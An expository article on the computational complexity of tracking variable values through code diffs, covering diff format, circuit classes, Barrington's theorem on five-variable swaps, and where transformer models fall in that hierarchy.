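# Tracking variable values through code diffs: swaps, aliases and line offsets

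## Diffs, program state and the circuit classes used to measure difficulty

A diff, or patch, is a text file that lists the lines removed from one version of a file and the lines added to make the next, so anyone with the old version can rebuild the new one. Programmers share and review changes in this form. A reviewer, whether a colleague or a language model, may have to work out what a variable holds after many updates, or where in a file an edit will land. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they require, describes fairly exactly how hard such questions are for machines that do most of their work in parallel.

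The diff below adds one line to a small Python script that moves the names of three databases around among three variables.

```
--- old/rotate.py
+++ new/rotate.py
@@ -1,6 +1,7 @@
 live = "customers"
 standby = "replica"
 spare = "scratch"
+live, standby = standby, live
 standby, spare = spare, standby
 live, spare = spare, live
 live, standby = standby, live
```

A statement such as `live, standby = standby, live` is a swap: it exchanges the contents of two variables. The rest of the new file does not appear in the diff, because nothing in it changes. With line numbers, it runs:

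```
 8  standby, spare = spare, standby
 9  live, standby = standby, live
10  live, spare = spare, live
11  standby, spare = spare, standby
12  live, standby = standby, live
13  standby, spare = spare, standby
14  erase(spare)
```

Suppose the replica can be rebuilt but the customer database can't. Whether the added line is safe or disastrous then depends on what `spare` holds at line 14, seven lines below the end of the diff. It holds "replica" in the old script and "customers" in the new one. The added line looks just like its neighbours, so the only way to find this out is to follow the swaps or run the script.

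### How to read the format

This is the unified format, which Wayne Davison designed. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *diff(1p)*, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, specifies it in full. The first two lines name the old and new files, and the complete format adds modification times after the names. One or more hunks follow. GNU, the free-software project behind the most common diff program, defines a hunk as showing one area where the files differ.

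The line with the `@@` marks is the hunk header. It gives the starting line and number of lines for the old file after the minus sign, and for the new file after the plus sign. So `-1,6 +1,7` means that six lines starting at line 1 of the old file correspond to seven lines starting at line 1 of the new file. In the body, each line starts with a space if it is a context line (one that both files share), a minus if it was removed, or a plus if it was added. A changed line appears as a removal followed by an addition. The old file's line count in the header therefore equals the number of context and removed lines, and the new file's equals the number of context and added lines.

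By default, a diff includes three lines of context on each side of a change, but the user can choose another number. With no context, the header above would become `@@ -3,0 +4 @@`. The old range is then empty, so its number is that of the line just before the gap, and a range of exactly one line can omit its count. Context helps the program that applies the diff find the right place. According to GNU's *Unified Format*, patch, the usual program for this, typically needs at least three lines of context. If more than six unchanged lines separate two edits, the default settings put them in different hunks and omit some of the lines between them. The diff also stops three lines after the last edit, so it doesn't include the `erase` call in the example.

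### Two kinds of state

A diff involves two kinds of state that are easy to confuse. The state of the text is which lines the file contains, in what order and under which numbers. The old file and the diff determine this completely, so a program can compute it without interpreting any Python. The run-time state is the values that all the variables hold after a given statement. The diff doesn't record these values, so finding them requires running the script or tracing it by hand. Rewording a thousand lines of comments leaves the run-time state unchanged, while adding one swap can change the value of every variable from that point on.

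A file's text and a running program's state are each the result of a sequence of updates. Edits to the text insert or delete lines, which shifts the numbers of the lines below, while statements in the running program change its variables.

The example is straight-line code, meaning code without branches or loops, in which every statement runs once and in order. For such code the run-time question takes a very clean form. Write the state as three letters for the contents of `live`, `standby` and `spare`, with c for customers, r for replica and s for scratch. The ten swaps of the new script then give

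crs → rcs → rsc → csr → scr → src → rsc → csr → crs → rcs → rsc

and the last letter is the database that the script erases.

One doesn't have to go through the list from left to right, however, because each update is a function from states to states, and two of them can be combined before the state they will act on is known. The first two swaps together make a rotation in which `live` receives what `standby` had, `standby` receives what `spare` had, and `spare` receives what `live` had. Composition is associative, so any grouping of neighbours gives the same result. If ten people each take a swap and then merge their results in pairs, they need four rounds (ten updates become five, then three, two, one). A thousand swaps need ten rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length of the code, and much of the theory concerns whether a fixed number of rounds could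 be enough for code of every length.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe state tracking in algebraic terms. A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. Here the elements are the possible updates, multiplication means doing one after the other, and the identity is the update that changes nothing. The word problem of a finite monoid is to compute the product of an arbitrarily long sequence of its elements. Tracking state in a world with finitely many states is such a word problem. This covers code whose variables pass a fixed set of values around, as in the script above, but not code with integers that can grow without limit.

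Their small example is a light switch. The monoid has two elements, 0 for leaving the switch alone and 1 for flipping it, and multiplication is addition modulo 2. The word 0011 has the product 0, because two flips put the switch back where it was. The product depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, a function called parity. Counting the flips is therefore a shortcut, since their order doesn't matter. Order does matter for swaps among as few as three variables, and swaps among five give a word problem with no known shortcut of comparable depth.

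### Five classes of problems

A circuit is a network of logic gates without cycles. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures parallel time, since gates that do not wait for each other can all work at once. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In the classes below, circuit size may grow no faster than some polynomial in n. Theorists usually also require that a single simple program can print the circuit for any given length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) points out that without this condition, known as uniformity, a family could have the answers to undecidable questions built into it, one per length.

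AC0 is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs. Finding the larger of two long numbers, such as timestamps, is in AC0. The first number is larger if it has a 1 at some position where the other has a 0 and all higher positions agree. A bank of gates can test every position at the same time, and one OR gate can combine the results. Parity is not in AC0, as Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s. These circuits therefore cannot track the light switch once the sequence gets long.

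TC0 keeps the constant depth and adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. This is enough to add up a long bill. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists the sum and product of n numbers, as well as division, among the operations in TC0. A TC0 circuit can also solve the light switch problem by checking, for each odd k, whether at least k inputs are 1 but not at least k + 1, then taking the OR of the results.

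In NC1, gates have only two inputs, but circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of n. An example problem is deciding whether a mail filter with many nested conditions applies to a message, given which basic conditions are true. This amounts to evaluating a Boolean formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), which is true. Merging updates pairwise is also in NC1, because for a fixed finite monoid each merge is a lookup in a table of fixed size.

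The two largest classes, L and P, are simpler to describe in terms of an ordinary sequential computer. L contains the problems that such a computer can solve with working memory logarithmic in n, enough for a few counters or pointers into a read-only input. One example is deciding whether a chain of two-way train lines connects two stations. P contains the problems that the computer can solve in time polynomial in n, such as recalculating a spreadsheet of yes/no cells where each cell combines earlier cells by "and", "or" and "not".

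The known inclusions are

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P.

The first inclusion is strict because of parity. The second holds because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can count n bits. The third holds because a sequential machine can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth while storing little more than its current path. The fourth holds because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so it either stops within polynomial time or loops forever.

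Nobody has proved whether any of the last three inclusions is strict. Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved unconditionally that even one problem in P lies outside TC0.

### Reductions and completeness

Without such proofs, theorists compare problems with each other. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, using only very limited computation. The light switch problem, for example, can be translated into tracking a variable through swaps. Each 1 in the sequence becomes the statement `a, b = b, a`, and each 0 becomes `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing. At the end, `a` holds its original value exactly when the number of 1s is even. Each statement depends on a single bit of the input, so the translation takes almost no computation, and an AC0 circuit that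 tracked `a` through such code would give an AC0 circuit for parity. No such circuit exists, so tracking swaps between just two variables is provably outside AC0.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The mail filter is complete for NC1, the train lines for L and the spreadsheet for P. Completeness lets us apply a conjecture about classes to a particular problem. If one NC1-complete problem had TC0 circuits, the reductions would give TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1. So if the two classes differ, every NC1-complete problem is outside TC0.

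### Where transformers fall

Essentially all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, which is called attention, and then applies a function to its own result. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue that circuits are a better measure for transformers than the older hierarchy of grammars and automata, because transformers are parallel and have fixed depth, while automata suit models that go from one state to the next.

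The central theorem, from Merrill and Sabharwal, applies to a transformer with d layers whose numbers all have at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. A uniform family of threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d computes the same function as the transformer, where s is the constant depth of a circuit that adds n such numbers. This depth does not depend on n, so one forward pass computes only TC0 functions.

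In the proof, an input of c·log n bits can take only n^c different values, so a look-up table of polynomial size can compute any function of it, and such a table is a circuit of depth 3. The first 3 in the formula is the depth of the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each layer then uses three more tables, one for the attention scores, one for the weighted terms and one for the function at the end, which add 9 to the depth. It also uses two sums over all n positions, one to normalise the weights and one to compute the average, which add 2s. Only these sums require counting, which is why the theorem gives TC0 and not AC0. A model with 32 layers therefore has depth 291 + 64s, regardless of the length of the diff.

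This result depends on several conditions. The limit on precision matters least, though it looks the most artificial. Logarithmically many bits are enough to write down any position in the input. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains that with a constant number of bits, the weights of an attention step that spreads evenly over a long enough input would all round to zero. Constant precision only lowers the upper bound, to AC0 according to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). Chiang proved that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits grows polynomially with n.

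The fixed number of layers matters. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers that repeat their layers about log n times and receive extra blank tokens as working space recognise exactly TC1, the class with threshold gates and logarithmic depth, which contains all of NC1. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the corresponding class with constant precision is AC1, which also contains NC1. The restriction to one forward pass matters just as much. The theorem does not cover a model that reads back its own output, and chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, is a way past the bound.

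If a question about code is NC1-complete and TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can answer it correctly in one forward pass for every input of every length. A model could still be right on most inputs, since the argument concerns exact solutions, or on all inputs up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal state that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small. The theorem therefore implies nothing about any particular short diff, such as the ten swaps in `rotate.py`.

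The theory describes what happens as n grows without limit, but real models have a maximum input length. Strobl and colleagues defend the assumption of unlimited length by arguing that the maximum keeps rising, and that fixing it would make every problem finite and remove the distinctions between most of the classes. On balance, I think their argument justifies using the theory as a guide to what happens as diffs get longer, but it doesn't establish how many lines a diff needs before trouble should start.

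Membership in TC0 does not guarantee success either. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, including the TC0 bound, with the behaviour of small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that it is easy. Parity is in TC0, so the bound does not rule out a transformer that computes it, yet the small transformers in the experiments failed to fit even the training data. That failure seems to come from the training procedure rather than from what the architecture can express, so a model's failure on a long run of swaps would not by itself show that circuit depth was the cause.

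## Why swapping five variables is a permutation word problem

Swap code becomes hard, as far as anyone knows, once it has five variables. This program is a short example:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
c, e = e, c
a, d = d, a
```

Python reads both variables on the right before it changes either one, so each of the last four lines is a clean exchange, like the three-line version with a temporary variable in other languages. With the values of `a` to `e` as five digits, the run is

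12345 → 21345 → 23145 → 23541 → 43521

and the program ends with 4, 3, 5, 2, 1.

Each swap line names only variables, so it takes the lines above the last one to work out that it swaps a 2 and a 4. The order of the lines also matters. Running the same four swaps in reverse order gives 5, 4, 2, 1, 3.

A permutation of five places is a rule that sends the contents of each place to some place, with no two going to the same one. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them. With "do one, then the other" as multiplication, they form S5, which is a group, meaning a monoid in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. A transposition is a permutation that exchanges two places and leaves the rest alone, and each swap statement is exactly that. The program is therefore the product

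(a b)(b c)(c e)(a d),

read from left to right. To compute it, follow each place through the four factors. Whatever starts in `a` goes to `b`, then to `c`, then to `e`. The contents of `e` go to `c`, those of `c` to `b`, those of `b` to `d` (by way of `a`), and those of `d` to `a`. So the whole program is a single cycle, a → e → c → b → d → a, or (a e c b d) for short. The starting values play no part in this. Five file names would travel the same way.

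### Translating permutations into code

The word problem of S5 is to compute the product of any sequence of these 120 permutations. Such a sequence becomes code if each permutation is replaced with a fixed block of swaps. For a cycle, the block swaps the first place with each of the others in turn. For example, the cycle (a b c d e) becomes "swap `a` with `b`, then with `c`, then with `d`, then with `e`", which turns 12345 into 51234. A cycle of k places takes k − 1 swaps, and a permutation made of several separate cycles takes one such series of swaps per cycle.

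Four swaps are enough to produce any permutation of five variables. Of the 120 permutations, one needs no swaps, 10 need one, 35 need two, 50 need three, and the 24 cycles through all five places need four. Padding the shorter blocks with `pass` gives every block exactly four lines.

The translator is then a table with 120 rows. Each block depends on only one permutation in the input, so the translator can write all the blocks at once without multiplying any permutations. The only hard part is computing their product. If a TC0 circuit could track five variables through swap code, putting the table in front of it would give a TC0 circuit for the word problem of S5. The opposite translation is even easier, because a swap program is already a sequence of elements of S5.

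Merrill and colleagues claim that evaluating Python code encodes S5. Their example is code that swaps entries in a five-element list containing a single 1 and four 0s. They write out a full proof for chess rather than Python, but say that similar reductions can be constructed for Python. The block translation above is one such reduction. In the chess version, a rook and four queens stand for the five values, and each transposition becomes twelve moves, half of them idle moves by the other side. The proof depends on a notation that gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. Standard notation also names the type of piece, which may make the tracking easier.

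The swaps can be restricted further. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) use only exchanges of neighbouring places, which in code are the four statements that swap `a` with `b`, `b` with `c`, `c` with `d`, and `d` with `e`. A block may then need up to ten lines instead of four, but its length is still fixed. They use these swaps to prove that following five or more identical cups through a video is as hard as the S5 word problem. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes a test that gives language models the problem directly as Python, with five integer variables and 8 to 128 swaps. An answer counts only if all five final values are right.

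### How a list of swaps can evaluate a formula

Barrington's doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986), proves a theorem that implies the product itself is hard to compute. Specifically, the word problem of S5 is hard for NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a list of permutations whose product shows whether the formula is true.

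The proof uses instructions, each of which reads one input bit and yields one permutation if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1. A list of instructions yields the product of their permutations. The aim is a list that yields the identity (everything stays where it was) when the formula is false, and a cycle through all five places when it is true. The proof in *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (Barrington, 2019) builds this list from the formula's inputs upwards.

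A formula that is a single input bit needs only one instruction, which yields the identity for 0 and, say, (a b c d e) for 1.

Any five-place cycle can stand for "true", because renaming the variables throughout the list turns one such cycle into any other without changing the list's length. If the cycle is (a c b e d) and the next step needs (a b c d e), swapping the names `b` and `c` and the names `d` and `e` produces it. Viola and Zhou (2009), in *Barrington's Theorem*, get the same effect by changing only the first and last instructions.

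To compute NOT, we multiply the formula's result by the inverse of the cycle. The product is the identity if the formula is true, because the cycle and its inverse cancel, and the inverse alone if it is false, which is also a five-place cycle. We can include the extra factor in the last instruction, so NOT adds no length either.

AND is harder. Suppose one list yields the cycle α when x is true, and another yields β when y is true. Running one after the other correctly gives αβ when both are true, but it gives α when only x is true, and the result should then be the identity. Barrington instead runs four lists, which yield α, β, α⁻¹ and β⁻¹ when their conditions hold. The product αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ is the commutator of α and β. If x is false, α and α⁻¹ drop out, leaving β and β⁻¹, which cancel. Likewise, α and α⁻¹ cancel if y is false. If both are true, the whole commutator remains, so α and β must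 be chosen to make it a five-place cycle too.

Barrington uses α = (a b c d e) and β = (a c e d b), written here with letters instead of his numbers. The swap code for x = y = 1 has four blocks, each of which swaps `a` with the other variables in a particular order.

| Block | Swap `a` in turn with | Values of `a` to `e` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| α | b, c, d, e | 5 1 2 3 4 |
| β | c, e, d, b | 1 3 5 4 2 |
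| α⁻¹ | e, d, c, b | 3 5 4 2 1 |
| β⁻¹ | b, d, e, c | 4 3 1 5 2 |

The 1 moved from `a` to `c`, the 3 from `c` to `b`, the 2 from `b` to `e`, the 5 from `e` to `d`, and the 4 from `d` to `a`, so the commutator is the five-place cycle (a c b e d). If x = 1 and y = 0, the code contains only the α and α⁻¹ blocks, and the eight swaps return the values to 12345. The code has no branches in any of these cases, because the translator reads x and y and selects which blocks to write.

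OR can be built from AND and NOT, since "x or y" is the same as "not (not x and not y)". Each AND or OR multiplies the length by at most four, so a formula with d levels of gates needs at most 4^d instructions. A balanced formula over 1,024 inputs has ten levels, so it needs at most 4^10 = 1,048,576 instructions, or 1,024 squared. A circuit of depth c·log₂ n needs at most n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n.

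All inputs of a given length use the same list of instructions. Translating an input into swap code requires only looking up one of its bits for each instruction and writing the corresponding block. *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication*, by Immerman and Landau, proves that the word problem for S5 remains complete for NC1 even under reductions this weak, where each bit of the translated problem depends on at most one bit of the original.

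### One variable is enough

The word problem is no easier if a reviewer needs the final value of only one variable, such as the `spare` that the earlier script erases, instead of the whole permutation. Barrington's construction always ends in either the identity or a single cycle that moves all five values, so `a` ends with its initial value exactly when the formula is false. In the AND gate above, `a` ends with 4 if both inputs are true and with 1 otherwise.

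Deciding whether `a` ends with its first value is therefore NC1-hard, even though the answer is a single bit. Merrill and colleagues use this version of the problem in their chess proof, where the question is whether the rook is back on its original square. For the same reason, their Python list can consist of one 1 and four 0s. The list has only five possible states, but the position of the 1 is enough to distinguish the identity from a five-place cycle.

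### Why two, three or four variables are easier

The AND gate works because α and β don't commute. If they did, αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ would be the identity, and the gate would give the same result for true and false. Two variables have only two permutations, which commute, so tracking swaps between them is the same as the light switch problem.

Some permutations of three variables don't commute, but using a commutator to compute AND fails once ANDs are nested. Every commutator in S3, the group of permutations of three objects, is a rotation or the identity. Rotations commute with each other, so an AND of two ANDs always gives the identity. S4 allows one more level. Its commutators are even permutations (products of an even number of swaps). Commutators of those are either the identity or double swaps such as (a b)(c d), which commute, so the third level gives only the identity.

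A group is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with the subgroup its commutators generate eventually leaves only the identity. S2, S3 and S4 are solvable. In S5, the first step leaves the 60 even permutations, a group called A5. The commutators of A5 generate all of A5, so the group never shrinks further, and one can nest AND gates to any depth. A5 is the smallest group that isn't solvable. Any other non-solvable group would also work in place of S5, although *A Note on Barrington's Theorem* points out that the programs may then be longer than 4^d.

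The complexity of the word problem depends on this structure, not on the number of states. Merrill and colleagues compare A5 with another group of 60 elements, which combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. That group is solvable and its word problem is in TC0, while the word problem for A5 is NC1-complete.

The failure of one trick doesn't prove that a problem is easy, but for three and four variables there are explicit shallow methods. In the case of three, number the variables 0, 1 and 2. Swapping 0 with 1 sends position p to 1 − p, modulo 3. Swapping 1 with 2 sends it to 0 − p, and swapping 0 with 2 sends it to 2 − p. So every swap subtracts the position from some number k. After an even number of swaps, the minus signs in front of p have cancelled, and the final position is

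p + (sum of k over the even-numbered swaps) − (sum of k over the odd-numbered swaps), modulo 3.

In the ten-swap version of `rotate.py`, with `live`, `standby` and `spare` as 0, 1 and 2, the values of k are 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0. The values in even-numbered positions add up to 2 and those in odd-numbered positions to 6, so every database moves by 2 − 6 = −4, which is 2 modulo 3. The customer database therefore goes from `live` to `spare`, where the script erases it. Working this out takes only two sums, which threshold gates can compute at constant depth, however long the script is. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) places the whole word problem of S3 in TC0 in a similar way, by tracking the parity of the transpositions and counting rotations modulo 3.

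Four variables need one more stage than three. Each update is a permutation of `a`, `b` and `c`, followed by a double swap or the identity. All the double swaps can be moved to the end of the product. Moving one past a permutation of `a`, `b` and `c` may turn it into a different double swap, but the three-variable method can work out which one for every position in the code at the same time. Double swaps commute with each other, so counting each kind modulo 2 is enough to compute their product.

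Researchers don't yet fully know how weak solvable groups are. Barrington proved that a list of instructions over S3 can compute the AND of n bits, but only if its length grows exponentially with n. One can build such a list one bit at a time because the commutator of a rotation and a swap is another rotation, but each step more than doubles the list's length. He and others conjecture that every solvable group needs exponential length for AND. They have proved this for S3 and for the even permutations of four objects, but not for S4. In his 2019 lecture, he notes that lists over S4 could conceivably still simulate all of NC1. Since the word problem of S4 is in TC0, that would make TC0 and NC1 equal.

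### Merging neighbours in pairs

The matching upper bound comes from merging neighbouring updates in pairs, as described earlier. Seven bits can encode any of the 120 permutations of five variables, so a fixed-depth circuit with 14 input bits and seven output bits can do each merge.

In the four-swap program, the first round merges (a b)(b c) into (a c b), while (c e)(a d) stays as it is because its two swaps share no variables. The second round combines the results into (a e c b d), the same cycle as before. In general, m swaps take about log₂ m rounds, so 1,024 swaps need ten. *Barrington's theorem*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same bound by starting with the whole program, repeatedly cutting it in half, and adding a constant depth each time it joins two halves.

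The total work hardly changes. Merging 1,024 swaps takes 1,023 merges, while going through them in order takes 1,024 updates. Merging helps because half of the merges can happen at once in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on.

Tracking five variables through swaps is in NC1, and Barrington's theorem shows that it is NC1-hard, so it is NC1-complete. The same is true for any larger number of variables, provided that number stays fixed as the code gets longer.

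### When the number of variables grows too

If longer programs also have more variables, the problem moves up to the complexity class L, which contains the problems solvable in logarithmic memory. Cook and McKenzie (1987), in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space*, proved that multiplying a sequence of permutations of n points is complete for L. Logarithmic memory is enough because a sequential machine following one value through the code only needs to store the current line number and the index of the variable that holds the value, and both numbers have logarithmically many bits.

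Tracking a value through swap code is at least as hard as deciding whether two stations in a network without loops are connected. A small example from Cook and McKenzie's paper has five stations, a, b, c, d and f, joined by the lines a–b, b–c, b–f and c–d. Each end of each line gets its own variable, eight in total. One round of code first rotates the contents of the variables at each station, which moves a value to the next line there, then swaps the two ends of every line, which carries the value along it. As the rounds repeat, a value that starts at a visits b, c, d, c, b, f and b before it returns to a, like a walker in a maze who keeps one hand on the wall. In a network without loops, the value passes through every station it can reach and no others, so following it shows whether two stations are connected.

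Each round here takes seven swaps, and the code repeats the round many times. Cook and McKenzie's translation produces a separate question for each possible number of rounds. Immerman and Landau replace those questions with a single one by attaching a long tail of extra stations to the destination. If the value can reach the destination, it is on the tail when the walk ends.

Merging in pairs still works with n variables, but a merge no longer has constant depth. Composing two lists of n positions requires looking up entries in a list of length n, which takes depth of about log n with two-input gates. The total depth is roughly log m times log n. If NC1 and L are different classes, no method reduces this to a single logarithm for all such programs.

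### What "cannot be done in TC0" means for swap code

If TC0 and NC1 are different, no TC0 circuit family gives the right answer for every five-variable swap program of every length. This result depends on TC0's polynomial size limit, because a constant-depth circuit of exponential size can store the answer for every possible program.

Liu and Lee still had to assume in 2026 that TC0 and NC1 differ, and researchers have guessed wrong in this area before. In 1983, Allan Borodin and colleagues conjectured that programs that remember only a fixed number of states between instructions would need more than polynomial length to compute the majority function, which tests whether most of the input bits are 1. Several later results seemed to support the conjecture, but Barrington's thesis refuted it by showing that polynomial-length programs with five states can compute everything in NC1, which includes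 majority.

The claim also doesn't rule out tracking swaps at realistic lengths. Li and colleagues describe how a transformer could merge neighbouring updates in pairs, so that each layer doubles the number of updates one vector summarises. Seven such layers would cover 128 swaps, the length of the longest programs in *Debugging code world models*. With 32 layers, the limit would be 2^32 swaps, or more than four billion, far more than in any diff a reviewer will see. A real model needs some of its layers to read the code, and it may never learn this method. But the theorem doesn't explain why a model of ordinary depth would fail on a hundred swaps.

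Nor does a worst-case theorem usually reveal much about typical inputs. This problem is an exception if the inputs are random enough. Suppose a circuit computes the full product correctly for 90% of uniformly random sequences of permutations. To solve a particular sequence g₁, …, gₘ, draw random permutations r₁, …, rₘ and give the circuit

g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …, rₘ₋₁⁻¹gₘrₘ.

Each r except the last cancels with its inverse, so the product is g₁g₂…gₘ followed by rₘ, which is easy to undo. The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was, so the circuit is right with probability 90%. Repeating this with fresh random draws and taking a vote makes errors as rare as needed and adds only constant depth. A shallow circuit that was usually right on random sequences would therefore yield a shallow randomised method that works on every sequence. However, the code people write is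 far from random, and it also overwrites variables, which a permutation cannot represent.

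## Which assignments stay within constant-depth threshold circuits

Most assignments overwrite a variable's old value. This can make tracking easier, because a line that stores a constant in `x` makes the earlier history of `x` irrelevant. How hard it is to find a final value therefore depends mainly on whether the right side of each assignment is a constant, the old value plus a constant, or another variable.

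To set parsing aside, suppose every line contains one assignment in a fixed-width format. A circuit can then extract the name being assigned and the expression on the right-hand side. The number of names may grow with the code, but an AC0 circuit can still check whether two names match by comparing all their bits in parallel.

### Constants: find the last write

```
timeout = 30
retries = 3
timeout = 5
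retries = 0
timeout = 60
retries = 2
```

This code ends with `timeout` equal to 60, because the last write wins. As a formula, `timeout` ends as 60 exactly when

∃i [ line i is `timeout = 60` ∧ ∀j ( j > i → line j does not write to `timeout` ) ].

The final value of `timeout` is 60 if some line writes 60 to it and no later line writes to it. The circuit has one AND gate per line to check this condition, and a single OR gate combines the results. For long constants, a copy of the circuit for each bit checks whether the last write sets that bit to 1. The depth does not depend on the number of lines, so the problem is in AC0.

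*Logic Meets Algebra*, a survey of links between logic, automata and circuits, contains almost the same formula, for finding the last a in a word. It also shows how to turn any formula of this kind into an AC0 circuit. Each "there exists" becomes an OR gate with one wire per position, each "for all" becomes an AND gate, and facts about positions alone, such as j > i, are fixed when the circuit is built. Conversely, such formulas can express everything in AC0 if they may use arbitrary relations between positions.

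The circuit above uses n + 1 gates for n lines, and no circuit can be much smaller. Göller and Manuel (2026), in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, prove that if a question can be answered by tracking finitely many states, its smallest circuits have constant, nearly logarithmic or linear size. When lines that do nothing may appear anywhere, the size can be below linear only if every update that has the same effect whether applied once or twice commutes with all the others. Writing 60 twice has the same effect as writing it once, but `timeout = 60` and `timeout = 5` don't commute, so last-write lookup needs linearly many gates.

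### Counters: add what follows the last reset

```
1  stock = 10
2  stock += 4
3  stock = 3
4  stock += 5
5  stock += 2
```

Line 3 resets the counter, so lines 1 and 2 have no effect on the result, which is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. Let cᵢ be the constant on line i. Then

final value = Σᵢ cᵢ · [no line after i resets the counter],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the code never resets the counter, its initial value joins the sum as line 0. One AND gate per line computes the bracket, and a second layer replaces the constants that don't count with zeros. What remains is the sum of n numbers, which threshold gates can compute in constant depth, so counters are in TC0.

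Counters are not in AC0. A string of bits can be translated into code that starts with `x = 0`, then has `x += 1` for each 1 and `x += 0` for each 0. The last binary digit of the final `x` is the parity of the string, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. Checking whether `x` has reached k in the same code is equivalent to evaluating a threshold gate. A circuit that could do this for any k could replace any threshold gate, so no class weaker than TC0 is enough for counters in general.

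Multiplication by constants is also fine. If every line has the form `x = a*x + b`, with its own constants aᵢ and bᵢ, then

final value = Σᵢ bᵢ · (product of all aₖ with k > i),

again with the initial value as line 0. A reset has a = 0, and an ordinary increment has a = 1. TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers as well as add them, so this code stays in TC0 too. Merrill and colleagues use a sum of this form to prove that Mamba, a neural network that carries a running state from token to token, computes only TC0 functions. Mamba's state has many coordinates, but each has its own multiplier, so the coordinates don't mix.

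### Copies: one lookup leads to another

A last-write lookup may not give the value when the right-hand side is a variable. If the last write to `a` is `a = b`, the value is whatever `b` held just before that line. The last write to `b` before it may be another copy, and so on.

Three copies are enough to make a swap:

```
t = a
a = b
b = t
```

If `a` and `b` start as 1 and 2, the copies `t = a`, `a = b`, `b = t` set `t` to 1, `a` to 2 and `b` to 1, which swaps `a` and `b`. With one spare name `t`, any five-variable swap program from the previous section can therefore be rewritten as copies, using three lines for each swap. Tracking plain copies over six names thus includes the word problem of S5, so it is NC1-hard. It is also in NC1, because blocks of copies can be merged in pairs, as with swaps. Each name ends with the initial value of one of the six, so a block can have at most 6⁶ = 46,656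 different effects.

The lines `a = b` and `a = "replica"` do the same thing whenever `b` holds "replica", but the second includes the value, so a reader can skip the history of `b`. Merrill and colleagues find a similar dependence on wording in stories about who has which object. They note that one published format for such stories is not NC1-complete, while their own version, in which people trade coins, is.

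### When each name is assigned only once

Never reusing a name doesn't necessarily make code easy to track. Compilers often rewrite programs so that each write gets its own version of the name. In the version on the right below, the number after each name is the line that wrote it, with 0 for initial values.

```
t = a          t1 = a0
a = b          a2 = b0
b = t          b3 = t1
```

The number for each use of `a` comes from the last line above it that wrote to `a`. Finding that line is again last-write lookup, so an AC0 circuit can convert all the copies at once. If single-assignment code were in TC0, then copies over six reused names would be too, and TC0 would equal NC1.

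The general case appears to be even harder. If we draw an arrow from each name to the name on the right of its assignment, every name has at most one outgoing arrow and all arrows point to earlier lines, so the arrows form a forest whose roots are constants and initial values. Finding a name's value means following the arrows to a root. A sequential machine can do this while storing only its current position, so the problem is in L.

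Reachability in directed graphs with at most one outgoing arrow per point is also complete for L. Cook and McKenzie list it among the known complete problems and say that it is probably not in NC1. Grohe, Grußien and colleagues, in *L-Recursion and a new Logic for Logarithmic Space*, call the problem deterministic reachability and describe it as complete for L.

Turning such a graph into code requires some care, because its arrows can form cycles, while code must assign a name before reading it. The solution is to make a new set of names for each step of the path. Fleischer (2018), in *On the Complexity of the Cayley Semigroup Membership Problem*, calls this the layer technique. For a graph with arrows from p to q and from q to r, the following code tests whether p leads to r:

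```
p0 = "no"
q0 = "no"
r0 = "yes"
p1 = q0
q1 = r0
r1 = r0
p2 = q1
q2 = r1
r2 = r1
```

`p2` gets its value from `q1`, which gets it from `r0`, so the answer is "yes". The destination r and any other point without an outgoing arrow copy themselves in every round, so a path that reaches r early stays there. With n points, a path that never repeats a point has at most n − 1 steps, so n² assignments are enough. The translation is simple because each line of code depends on at most one arrow.

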